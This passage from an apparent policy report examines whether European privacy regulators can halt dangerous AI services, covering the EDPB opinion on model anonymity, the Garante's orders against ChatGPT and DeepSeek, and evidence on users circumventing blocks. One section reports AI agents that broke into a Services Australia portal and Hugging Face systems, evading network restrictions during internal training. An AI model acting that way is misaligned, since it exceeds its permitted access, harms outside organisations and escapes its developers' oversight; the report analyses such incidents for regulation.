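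A chatbot processes whatever its users type, which is why the Garante could stop ChatGPT. The model behind the chatbot less obviously contains personal data when nobody is using it, because it consists of numbers rather than records about people. If those numbers do hold personal data, storing or copying the model is processing, which an authority can restrict.

The DPC put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in September 2024, and the EDPB answered it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It held that personal data from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous, and so free of personal data, only if it meets two conditions:

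- There is no significant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
- There is no significant chance that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, deliberately or by accident.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. The authority must also consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never qualify, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

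The developer has to prove its case. The authority should look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques that limit what a model memorises, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can treat that as a breach in itself.

A language model trained on much of the web would have difficulty passing the EDPB's test. A chatbot that can tell a user where a politician went to school is probably revealing personal data from its training, and data about one person is enough to fail. The EDPB did not apply the test to any named model, and a developer could argue about what counts as significant, but most of today's frontier chatbots probably run on models that contain personal data in the legal sense. The first premise is therefore true, but it excludes fewer systems than one might expect.

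### What an authority may order after unlawful training

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it had no right to use. The EDPB said that if partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The authority can do this without a request from anyone whose data is involved.

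To judge whether the order is proportionate, the authority may weigh the risks to the people whose data the developer used, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider a milder remedy, such as retraining the model. The developer of an expensive model would surely propose a milder remedy first.

Even an order to erase a model would not depend on how dangerous the model was. An authority could order a start-up to erase a harmless model trained on stolen medical records. It might have no grounds to act against a model trained on chemistry papers and computer code with the authors' names removed, however good that model was at designing nerve agents. And a developer that had to erase a dangerous model could train another with the same abilities on data that complied with privacy law.

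The EDPB's opinion also leaves developers a way to keep using a model they trained unlawfully, if they can make it anonymous. The authority can still act against the training, but the GDPR does not apply to running the model as long as that involves no personal data. It does apply to any personal data that users later type in, but the unlawful training should not make that processing unlawful too. Making the model anonymous would improve privacy without making the model any less dangerous.

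### Keeping a dangerous but compliant model offline

The remedies in the Italian cases have the same limitation. If ChatGPT in 2023 had been able to guide a novice through an attack on a hospital network, OpenAI could have supplied all the notices, opt-outs and age checks the Garante wanted without removing that ability.

Suppose a developer has done everything the GDPR requires, and an authority learns that its model has this ability. To keep the model offline, the authority would have to find a breach, or at least a likely one. The most promising place to look is the legal basis. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB lets authorities weigh its interest against the further consequences for the people whose data it uses. The EDPB's opinion mentions the risk that malicious use of a model poses to people's safety, and adds that authorities may check whether the developer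 has controls against uses such as phishing, fraud and disinformation. A regulator could therefore argue that the developer's interest is outweighed by the risk that criminals will use the model to attack the people whose data trained it.

This is probably the closest the GDPR comes to a test for danger, but a court might reject it. The balancing test concerns the effects of using someone's data. If an attack harms a hospital patient in Lyon, the harm is no worse because her blog was in the training data. The developer could also end the breach by removing the blog, without making the model any safer.

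The duty to consult the authority about a high risk has a similar weakness, because the risk has to come from the processing of personal data and the developer makes the first assessment. Once consulted, the authority normally has up to eight weeks to reply, and it can use its full powers if it thinks the processing would break the law, in particular because the developer has done too little about the risk. A privacy authority might also rely on the rule that an interest must be lawful to count as legitimate. If a separate law banned the release of such a model, the authority could reject the developer's interest on that ground, but the regulator enforcing that law could presumably stop the model anyway.

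An authority could instead look for an ordinary privacy fault, which many frontier developers probably have. In an emergency, acting on that fault might secure a halt for a few weeks. But the developer could end the halt by correcting the fault, and a court might object if the authority was plainly using something like a missing privacy notice as a pretext. The US government also used a law written for another purpose when it stopped Fable 5. But export controls at least concern dangerous technology, so officials could keep them in place until they were satisfied about the danger.

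### Three systems under Article 58(2)(f)

The table applies the power to limit or ban processing to three systems, assuming that each is dangerous.

| | Public chatbot used in Italy | Model used only in its developer's US offices | Open weights run on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there personal data? | Yes, in what users type and probably in the model | Probably, in the model or in what staff give it | Possibly, in the model or in what the owner types |
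| Does the GDPR apply? | Yes | Doubtful | Not if the use is purely personal |
| Who would receive the order? | The developer | The developer, in the US | Each person running a copy, if the authority can find them |
| What grounds would it need? | A proven or suspected privacy breach | A proven or suspected privacy breach | A proven or suspected privacy breach |
| What would stop? | The service in Italy | At most, some uses of Europeans' data | Very little |

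The public chatbot is the easy case, because an order against it would work much as the 2023 order did, except that the Garante would need to use the urgency procedure if the developer had a base in Ireland.

For the model in the US offices, the main difficulty is the GDPR's territorial scope. The EDPB (2019) explained that the law applies to particular processing and not to a company as a whole, so a developer's chatbot can fall under the GDPR while its internal research does not. Article 3(2) probably does not cover the internal model, because the developer is not offering it to people in the EU and need not use it to monitor them.

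Under Article 3(1), an authority would have to link the internal work to the developer's European office. BDK Advokati's *When does GDPR apply to a non-EU entity?* describes the link as close when, for example, the office's marketing helps make the service profitable. A model the company doesn't sell has no marketing, though an authority could argue that staff use it to build products the European office does sell. The authority might also find less personal data to object to, because the EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less resistance to attack than a public one to count as anonymous.

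An authority would still have some power over data the developer collected from European users, as the DPC showed with X. But X kept Grok running, and a developer could presumably keep an internal model running too.

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home for personal use is outside the GDPR, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts "purely personal or household" activity. The exemption would hardly cover a criminal who used the model to sort through stolen records, but that case would fall to the police, who would first have to find the person. Companies are easier to reach. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, particularly if an authority or court has already found a breach. An authority could therefore order European companies to stop using the model. It might also order the developer to stop distributing the weights,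 but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

Whether the power is missing "where it matters most" depends on the danger in question. The GDPR covers public chatbots best, which offers some reassurance about misuse by their users, although an authority would have to act on data protection grounds rather than on the misuse itself. If the concern is a system escaping its developer's control, the model in the US offices matters more, and the argument that the power is missing there looks right.

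### What a regulator gets to hear about

An authority also has to know that there is something to stop. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

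In this case, an internal model caused trouble outside its developer's offices. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was training a model for internal use only, without the safeguards of its public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the incident and admitted that it should have responded better.

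OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

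Article 33 of the GDPR sets a much tighter deadline. An organisation must, where feasible, report a personal data breach to its authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner but still eight weeks after the break-in.

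But Article 33 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. It covers only breaches of personal data. The portal held aggregate data on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. The duty to report also falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which was Services Australia rather than OpenAI.

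Hall (2026), in *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, thinks a breach like this might not have met the UK's reporting threshold either, because OpenAI had contained it and it arguably caused no harm or distress. Hall, a data protection specialist at Bellevue Law, prefers the clearer American rule for health data, which requires public notice within 60 days if a breach affects more than 500 people. That rule would not have required notice here, since apparently no one was affected.

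An unreleased model hacked a government website to complete an ordinary research task. The break-in was alarming as evidence about AI, though trivial as a privacy matter. It is probably the best single case for the argument that privacy law is aimed at the wrong danger, because a privacy regulator would have had no right to be told the facts that would most interest a safety regulator.

A better reporting rule would still depend on what the developer knows. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal testing got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. According to Perez, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the break-in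 when it shut the intruders out, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were responsible.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic learned of incidents late. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident does little good if the developer discovers it by reading old logs. Legislators would also have to require developers to monitor their internal agents as they run.

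### What privacy authorities could still contribute

Defenders of the privacy authorities can reply that experience matters more in a regulator than good design. The authorities are already independent, have investigators, and can issue emergency orders, which companies have obeyed. A new AI regulator might need years to acquire all this, so legislators could instead widen the grounds on which the existing authorities may act.

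This is a good argument for keeping the institutions, but they would need different expertise. In June 2026 the National Security Agency and CAISI judged whether Anthropic had dealt with the weakness in Fable's safeguards. It is not clear that any data protection authority could have done that work.

Wider legal grounds might not be enough either. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for agents. Past incidents are a poor sample of catastrophic risks, but the result suggests that even a regulator with ideal legal powers might order an agent to stop when nobody has the means to stop it.

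Privacy and safety may overlap more for AI agents than for chatbots. No privacy order will remove a chatbot's knowledge of hacking, but an agent needs access to accounts and systems before it can act, and many of those hold personal data. The Data Protection Commission describes the access that agents gain through email and messaging services as "on an unprecedented scale". An order that kept an agent out of people's messages would protect their privacy and also deprive a misbehaving agent of material for blackmail or convincing fraud.

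The commitments the DPC obtained in December 2026 don't go that far, because they concern training on private messages and don't stop agents from reading them. An order of this kind would also have done nothing about the Medicare breach. That agent broke in without using anyone's account or password, and as far as OpenAI could tell, it read no personal data once inside.

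## Whether a company that refuses can be made to stop

An order to stop, whether for privacy or safety, works only if someone carries it out. OpenAI complied with one in 2023, but it had a European market to protect. If that was its main reason, regulators can stop only developers that have something to lose in Europe.

The best test is the case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against DeepSeek as it had against OpenAI, and threatened the same penalties. Neither company had a recognised base in the EU when the Garante acted against it. But OpenAI was selling subscriptions in Italy and preparing to open in Dublin. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free, ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, and denied that EU privacy law applied to it.

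### From the first questions to the order

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and within two weeks it topped the download charts. D'Ottavio reports in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, where they got it, what legal basis they had for using it, and in which country they stored it. They had 20 days to answer.

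The next day the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, as Pollina reported in *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) he did not know whether this "was down to us or not". DeepSeek later said it had removed the app voluntarily. The removal was the most visible change in the case, and it happened before the Garante had ordered anything.

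In its reply, dated 29 January, DeepSeek said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone, but the website still worked from Italy. DeepSeek had restricted new registrations because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks", but people who already had accounts could still log in.

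DeepSeek's legal argument that it had never entered the Italian market was weak, because it had put its app in the Italian app stores. The argument was not absurd, though, since a website's owner does not fall under the GDPR merely because Europeans can open the site.

The Garante issued its order the same day. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches it found: a privacy policy that was only in English and did not properly explain the legal basis for each use of data, storage in China without the required safeguards, no EU representative, and a failure to cooperate. The order took effect on receipt and banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. This ban was "definitive", unlike the temporary one on ChatGPT, although the Garante had sent its first questions only two days earlier.

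### Serving and ignoring the order

The Garante then had to deliver the order. It asked the Italian embassy in Beijing for help, and the embassy passed the document to the Chinese foreign ministry. The embassy warned that it could not guarantee the Chinese authorities would deliver the order or even reply, according to the Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). This could have been a serious problem because the ban took effect on receipt, but DeepSeek wrote back, and the Garante took the reply as proof that the company had received the order.

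DeepSeek told the Garante that it was technically impossible to block access from Italy. The Garante credits the company with partial compliance for removing the app, though the app had disappeared the day before the Garante issued the order. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

The claim that blocking Italian users is technically impossible is hard to believe. OpenAI blocked them in 2023, and DeepSeek itself later promised another Italian authority that it would show Italian terms of use to users with Italian internet addresses. If DeepSeek can recognise Italian connections, it can also refuse them, even if some users find a way round the block.

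That other authority was the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In April 2025, two months after the Garante's ban, it opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. This time DeepSeek cooperated. It attended a hearing in September, offered commitments, and revised them twice. In December the authority made them binding and closed the case without finding a breach (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian, a full Italian translation of its terms, and technical work to reduce false answers.

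The competition authority noted that the translated terms would be the site's first national adaptation anywhere in the world. The authority was arranging for DeepSeek to serve Italians better, but its decision does not mention that the Garante, another Italian authority, had forbidden the company to handle Italians' data less than a year earlier.

### What people in Italy can still reach

The latest dated evidence that the web chat works from Italy comes from the same case. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the ban, the competition authority's officials asked the chatbot how it was and asked it to explain Pythagoras' theorem, and it answered both times.

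DeepSeek's website is probably still open to users in Italy in late 2026. The company had 90 days from the December decision to introduce the Italian warnings and terms, and its commitments have no end date, so it evidently expected to keep serving Italian users. The Garante's annual report, published in summer 2026, describes no later block. There is no sign that the app has returned to the Italian stores.

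### Legal force and the wish to stay

The comparison suggests that OpenAI complied in 2023 mainly because it wanted to stay in the market. The authority, the power and the penalties were the same in both cases, but only OpenAI withdrew its service.

Although DeepSeek disobeyed the Garante, it was willing to obey Italy's competition authority. A likely explanation is that the competition authority asked for warnings and a translation, whereas the Garante told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data altogether. DeepSeek may also have become more interested in Europe by the autumn. The size of the possible fine does not explain the difference, since the competition authority can impose up to €10 million for breaking commitments, while the GDPR allows at least twice that for disobeying the Garante.

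If that explanation is right, whether a company complies depends heavily on what the regulator asks for. A company with little at stake in a country may accept conditions there that are easy to meet and still ignore an order to leave. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to halt a dangerous system, because a halt is about the most demanding thing a regulator can ask for.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's managers may have taken the threat of prosecution in Italy more seriously than DeepSeek's did, since they had more reason to do business there. Refusal also isn't limited to Chinese companies. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company that also has no EU base, has become the standard example of a business that European privacy authorities cannot force to comply.

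### Why the Garante could not block the site

When a company will not geoblock a country, the country's internet providers can block its service instead. A provider can stop its lookup service from translating the site's name into a numerical address (DNS blocking). It can also refuse to carry traffic to that address, though this may cut off unrelated sites that share it. Either method could also stop an installed app, because the app has to contact the company's servers to answer a question.

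Italian internet providers already block illegal betting sites and pirated content. The communications authority, AGCOM, can have illegal football streams blocked during a match. But those powers come from gambling and copyright laws, and no law obliges providers to block a service because the Garante has banned it.

The Garante still tried to get DeepSeek blocked by writing to AIIP, an association of internet providers that does not include the largest ones, such as TIM and Fastweb. It pointed out DeepSeek's breach but did not ask outright for a block, because it had no legal basis for doing so. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that AIIP said it was open to talks but would not block anything unless obliged to. This was a reasonable answer, since a provider that cut off a lawful website because of a letter could face complaints from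 its customers.

Longo observed that the word "blocks" in the Garante's January press release looked optimistic in hindsight. The Garante could still impose a fine, but DeepSeek has no offices outside China, so collecting the money would probably require help from the Chinese authorities. The annual report's account of the case does not mention a fine.

The criminal penalty for disobeying the Garante is also limited, because Article 170 of Italy's privacy code now allows prosecutors to act only if an injured party files a complaint. The Garante has objected that disobedience harms public authority as well as the individuals concerned, and wants prosecutors to be able to act on their own initiative again.

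Other European authorities could not easily make up for this. The Greek, Austrian and French authorities opened their own inquiries into DeepSeek, and in February 2025 the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover other generative AI companies that have no lead authority. The taskforce has discussed joint action, but authorities acting together would still need somebody to carry out their orders.

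### Whether Italy has changed the law

On 11 September 2025 the Garante asked Parliament and the government for the power to block online services that break data protection law, including services run by companies based abroad. It proposed AGCOM's powers as the model. Its annual report records no answer, and Italy does not appear to have passed such a law since.

In May 2026 opposition deputies introduced a bill that would come close in one area. *Disposizioni per la tutela dell'identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini* (Ascani, Schlein and colleagues, 2026) would let AGCOM order platforms to remove illegal deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Platforms would have 30 minutes to obey an urgent order, and in the worst cases AGCOM could have the site blocked by name or address. The bill would not give these powers to the Garante, and they would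 not cover a chatbot with a bad privacy policy.

They might help with cases like Clothoff, a service that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Garante issued a temporary limitation order against it in October 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. The company behind it is based in the British Virgin Islands, so the Garante faced much the same problem as with DeepSeek.

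The Italian government's draft decree to apply the EU's AI Act does not seem to fill the gap either. It would make the national cybersecurity agency the main supervisor and leave the Garante a narrow role. In its July 2026 opinion on the draft, the Garante asked for several changes, but not for a power to block services (*Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026).

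One argument for caution is that the faults the Garante found in DeepSeek's privacy policy are common, and a power to cut off a whole service over them would give one regulator a lot of control over what people can read and use. A blocking power limited to serious dangers would be easier to defend, but someone would have to decide what counts as serious.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

German regulators tried to enforce data protection law against DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Her office had coordinated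 the step with three other German authorities, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025).

Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. The platform must consider the notice and decide what to do, but it does not have to remove anything. A notice can still put pressure on the platform, which can become liable for illegal content once it knows about it. But a notice gives the platform this knowledge only if the illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination, which is unlikely in a dispute about Chinese surveillance law and the GDPR.

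Google said it did not intend to remove the app. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that by August Apple had not replied and the app was still available in Germany. No removal has been reported since. Even if both companies had removed the app, the website would still have worked, as it did in Italy after the app disappeared from the stores there.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks the notice was a mistake. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his two objections. The first is that Kamp accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring data to China, but under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a company that collects data directly from users is not "transferring" it. Kamp has a partial answer, because her office also said that DeepSeek passed the data to Chinese processors, which might count as a transfer. The Garante avoided the problem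 by relying mainly on the GDPR's security rules.

His second objection is that a non-binding notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute. He would keep ordinary GDPR enforcement for companies that cooperate or have an EU base. For the rest, as a last resort, he proposes a formal order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, which the platform could challenge in court.

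This would be fairer to everyone involved, including DeepSeek. However, Article 9 sets out what an order must contain and how a platform must respond to it, and the power to issue one has to come from another law. Data protection authorities have clear powers over companies that process personal data, but it is doubtful whether those powers extend to a store that only distributes another company's app. Christakis's proposal may therefore need new legislation too.

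### Blocks in Asia

South Korea also got DeepSeek removed from the app stores in 2025. The measure suspended only new downloads, although Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* describes it as a temporary ban on the service. The practical result was similar to Italy's. The main difference was that DeepSeek cooperated with the South Korean regulator, whereas it denied the Garante's authority.

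Indonesia and Malaysia went further against Grok in January 2026, when people were using it to make fake nude images. Both states had the power to order blocks on their networks and did so without xAI's agreement. Italy blocks pirated football streams in much the same way. So the Garante's difficulty with DeepSeek was mainly legal, and legislators could remove it.

### What each point of control can stop

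A government that wants to keep an AI service out of its country can act on the company, the app stores or the internet providers.

| Who acts | What stops in that country | What continues there | Could the Garante compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, by geoblocking | The website and installed apps | Use through connections that appear foreign | It can order this, but struggles to enforce it against a company with no EU base |
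| The app store | New downloads | Installed apps and the website | Probably not |
| Internet providers | Ordinary connections to the website and installed apps | Use by people who get around the block | No |

The company has the most complete control, since it can block connections, close accounts and switch off features. It is also the only one of the three with a reason to refuse an order. Apple, Google and the internet providers have staff and assets in Europe and would lose little by cutting off one service, so they would probably obey a binding order. A regulator that expects defiance would benefit most from power over the internet providers, because blocking the app alone leaves the website open.

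Such a power would have made Italy's ban on DeepSeek largely effective. It would help against a danger that comes from people in Italy using a foreign chatbot.

But it would not reach the machines DeepSeek uses to train and run its models. Only China's government has the kind of power over DeepSeek that the US government used against Anthropic, and the Italian embassy could not even promise that Chinese officials would deliver the Garante's order.

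## Whether users get around a block

If a company or internet provider blocks an AI service, people who still want to use it can make their connection appear to come from another country, switch to a substitute, or run an open-weight model on their own computer. How much this matters depends on how many people do it and what harm the regulator wants to prevent.

Most of the evidence comes from Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in spring 2023. OpenAI cut off access overnight in Italy but not in neighbouring countries, which gave economists a natural experiment.

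### What happened to Italian programmers

The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared while the block was still in force. The two economists followed just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in output in Italy with the change over the same days in Austria and France, where ChatGPT still worked. They concluded that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, probably because programmers had spent those days finding a way around the block.

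The 50% fall was only in the chance that a programmer would publish a release (a packaged version of software for others to download) on a given day. That chance averaged about 2.4%, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity on GitHub did not change measurably.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. It covered over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison, and it found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported bugs.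 Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code at the time, and that beginners were bad at spotting them.

The quick recovery was a major reason to think that programmers had circumvented the block and got back to ChatGPT within days, but the newer study found no general collapse to recover from.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that Italian output was 6.4% lower during the block. Among the newest quarter of users it was 15.2% lower, which contradicts the finding that beginners did better. The longer period doesn't explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found an overall fall of 8.7% in the first week alone. The results may differ partly because they counted how much users did in a week, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a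 user had done anything on a given day.

Output is a poor measure of access, because a programmer whose work holds steady may have found a way back to ChatGPT or may never have needed it. Still, in Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates, the loss of output was about as large in the fourth week as in the first, though smaller in between. This hints that some programmers remained blocked, since the loss should have disappeared for good if nearly everyone had got around the block within days.

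### Searches for VPNs and use of Tor

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for more direct signs of circumvention. They collected daily figures for 25 EU countries on Google searches about VPNs and on the use of Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. They then used the other countries' figures to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block, a method called "synthetic control". They chose the estimate to match Italy's actual figures in the weeks before the block, and attributed any gap that opened afterwards to the block.

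On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above the estimate. Over the week, they averaged 20.6 points above it. Google's scale sets the busiest moment at 100, so these points measure search interest relative to that peak, not the share of Italians looking for a VPN.

Ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. Use of Tor "bridges", which are unlisted entry points to the network, was 9% to 10% higher over the week. The paper's proposed explanation is that people chose bridges to reduce the risk that ChatGPT would block them. That is doubtful, because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own network, not from the website. The rise may have come from people whose employers block Tor, or from something unrelated.

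The 2024 version reports the same numbers on circumvention, but they are now in an appendix and the authors call them "tentative". They had no daily figures on VPN use. Bonabi and colleagues add that searches for VPNs were higher during the block and fell afterward, which makes a link with ChatGPT more likely. But people may search for a VPN and never install one, and those who already have one don't need to search.

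Companies that sell VPNs also published figures, and the block was good publicity for them. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported AtlasVPN's estimate of a 400% increase, but called it an increase in usage in one place and in traffic in another, while the headline refers to downloads. It also reported that Italians were searching for "VPN" 600 times more. According to S News, searches rose from 14 to 100 on Google's scale, which is an increase of about 600%, to about seven times the earlier level.

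*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) examines a random sample of 750 Italian posts on X from around the time of the suspension. In 14 of them the writer claimed to be using a VPN, and another 17 gave instructions. The paper concludes that banning such technologies is "likely ineffective", but a few dozen posts and some search data are weak evidence for that.

None of this shows how many people kept using ChatGPT during the block, or for how long. OpenAI may be able to estimate both from its account records, but none of these researchers had those records.

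### Analysts and scientists

The block did stop some people. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies financial analysts' work using measures that detect AI-generated text. AI use by analysts in Italy fell during the block, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-generated.

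Office rules probably explain part of this. Not every employee would want to set up a VPN or be allowed to use one on a company network, as Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues noted in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), an earlier version of the study. Many of the programmers who share code on GitHub work for themselves or for small firms with fewer restrictions.

Users may get around a lasting restriction more than a short one. OpenAI does not allow the use of ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Early users needed both a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country, a stricter check than geoblocking alone. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained software to recognise words ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve", in the abstracts of scientific preprints. They estimated that ChatGPT had been used in about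 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries.

Most of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, and the gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public. The gap may exist because scientists who don't work in English have more reason to want help with it. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher where OpenAI barred it. The study shows that the restriction failed to keep use low among people who had a professional reason to get around it and several months to do so, although use in China might have been even higher without the restriction.

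### Switching to something else

A person who loses ChatGPT may turn to an alternative instead of trying to get it back. On the day of the block, an Italian user pointed out in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that Microsoft's Bing and OpenAI's API were still running. Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their products, so Italians could still reach those models without ChatGPT. Somebody also created PizzaGPT, a free Italian chatbot that The AI Report lists as an alternative to ChatGPT.

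Researchers disagree about what else people in Italy could use during the block, and neither account is quite right. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still available, but Google did not open Bard in the EU until July 2023. Bonabi and colleagues overlooked Bing when they wrote that the public had no other general-purpose model.

Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. If they had, the block should have reduced output less in projects using languages that Copilot supported. Output fell by about 5% in those projects and by about 8.5% in the others. The difference is consistent with some switching, but it is too small to rule out chance.

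Substitutes are much better and more numerous in 2026, so a block on one chatbot would probably inconvenience its users less. But to a regulator worried about a dangerous ability, substitutes matter only if they have that ability too. If one model is well ahead of the rest, the regulator no longer has to worry about people switching to a weaker one. The order would then have to cover the model in every product that uses it, as the US order of June 2026 did by naming the models themselves.

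### Withdrawal and open weights

A geoblock leaves the model running, so users can get around it by appearing to be in a country that isn't blocked. When a developer withdraws a model at its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, no member of the public can get an answer from it, wherever they appear to be, though they can still switch to another model.

Users can also run open-weight models, which limits what any halt can achieve, because neither a geoblock nor a worldwide withdrawal affects copies that people have already downloaded.

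People who run their own copy of an open-weight model also escape the developer's supervision and can remove the safeguards without the developer knowing. By contrast, an Italian who reaches a geoblocked chatbot through a foreign connection is still using the developer's service, so its filters apply and the developer can close the account.

Open weights probably made little difference to the Italian block, since Meta did not release its Llama model to the general public until July 2023. They would matter more now, but the largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people would rent access from a hosting company. A regulator could order that company to stop providing it. Such an order would work less well against a criminal group with its own machines.

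How much a halt achieves depends on how far the halted model is ahead of the best open one. If open models were a year behind, withdrawing a new frontier model would keep its abilities from the public for about a year, or longer if governments also restricted the publication of weights. If an open model already had the same dangerous ability, the withdrawal would achieve very little. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5.

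### How much leakage is too much

A privacy regulator can tolerate some users getting around a block, but a regulator trying to prevent a single disaster may not be able to. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in one country and a block stops 95% of them. If the harm to privacy is proportional to the number of users, it falls by about 95%, which most privacy regulators would consider a success.

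Suppose that one user in 10,000 would attempt serious misuse, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, and that the block is as likely to stop these people as anyone else. The expected number of attackers falls from 100 to 5, also a drop of 95%. But the chance that at least one of the remaining 50,000 users is an attacker is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. The table uses the same invented figures to show how a tighter block would change this chance.

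| Share of users stopped | Users left | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

The block would have to stop about 999 in 1,000 users to bring the chance below 10%. The studies of Italy do not show what share of users OpenAI's geoblock stopped, but nothing in them suggests it came close to that.

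### Whether friction is enough

A block can still be useful if some people get around it, because doing so takes time and effort and many will give up. Research on digital piracy that Bao and colleagues cite suggests that restrictions can discourage casual users even if they don't stop professional ones. The Italian analysts apparently used AI less because access had become inconvenient.

The example above is also too pessimistic if most attempts would fail. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the block reduces the chance of at least one successful attack from about 63% to about 5%. Several attackers still get through, but the block prevents most of the danger because the expected number of successes is now far below one.

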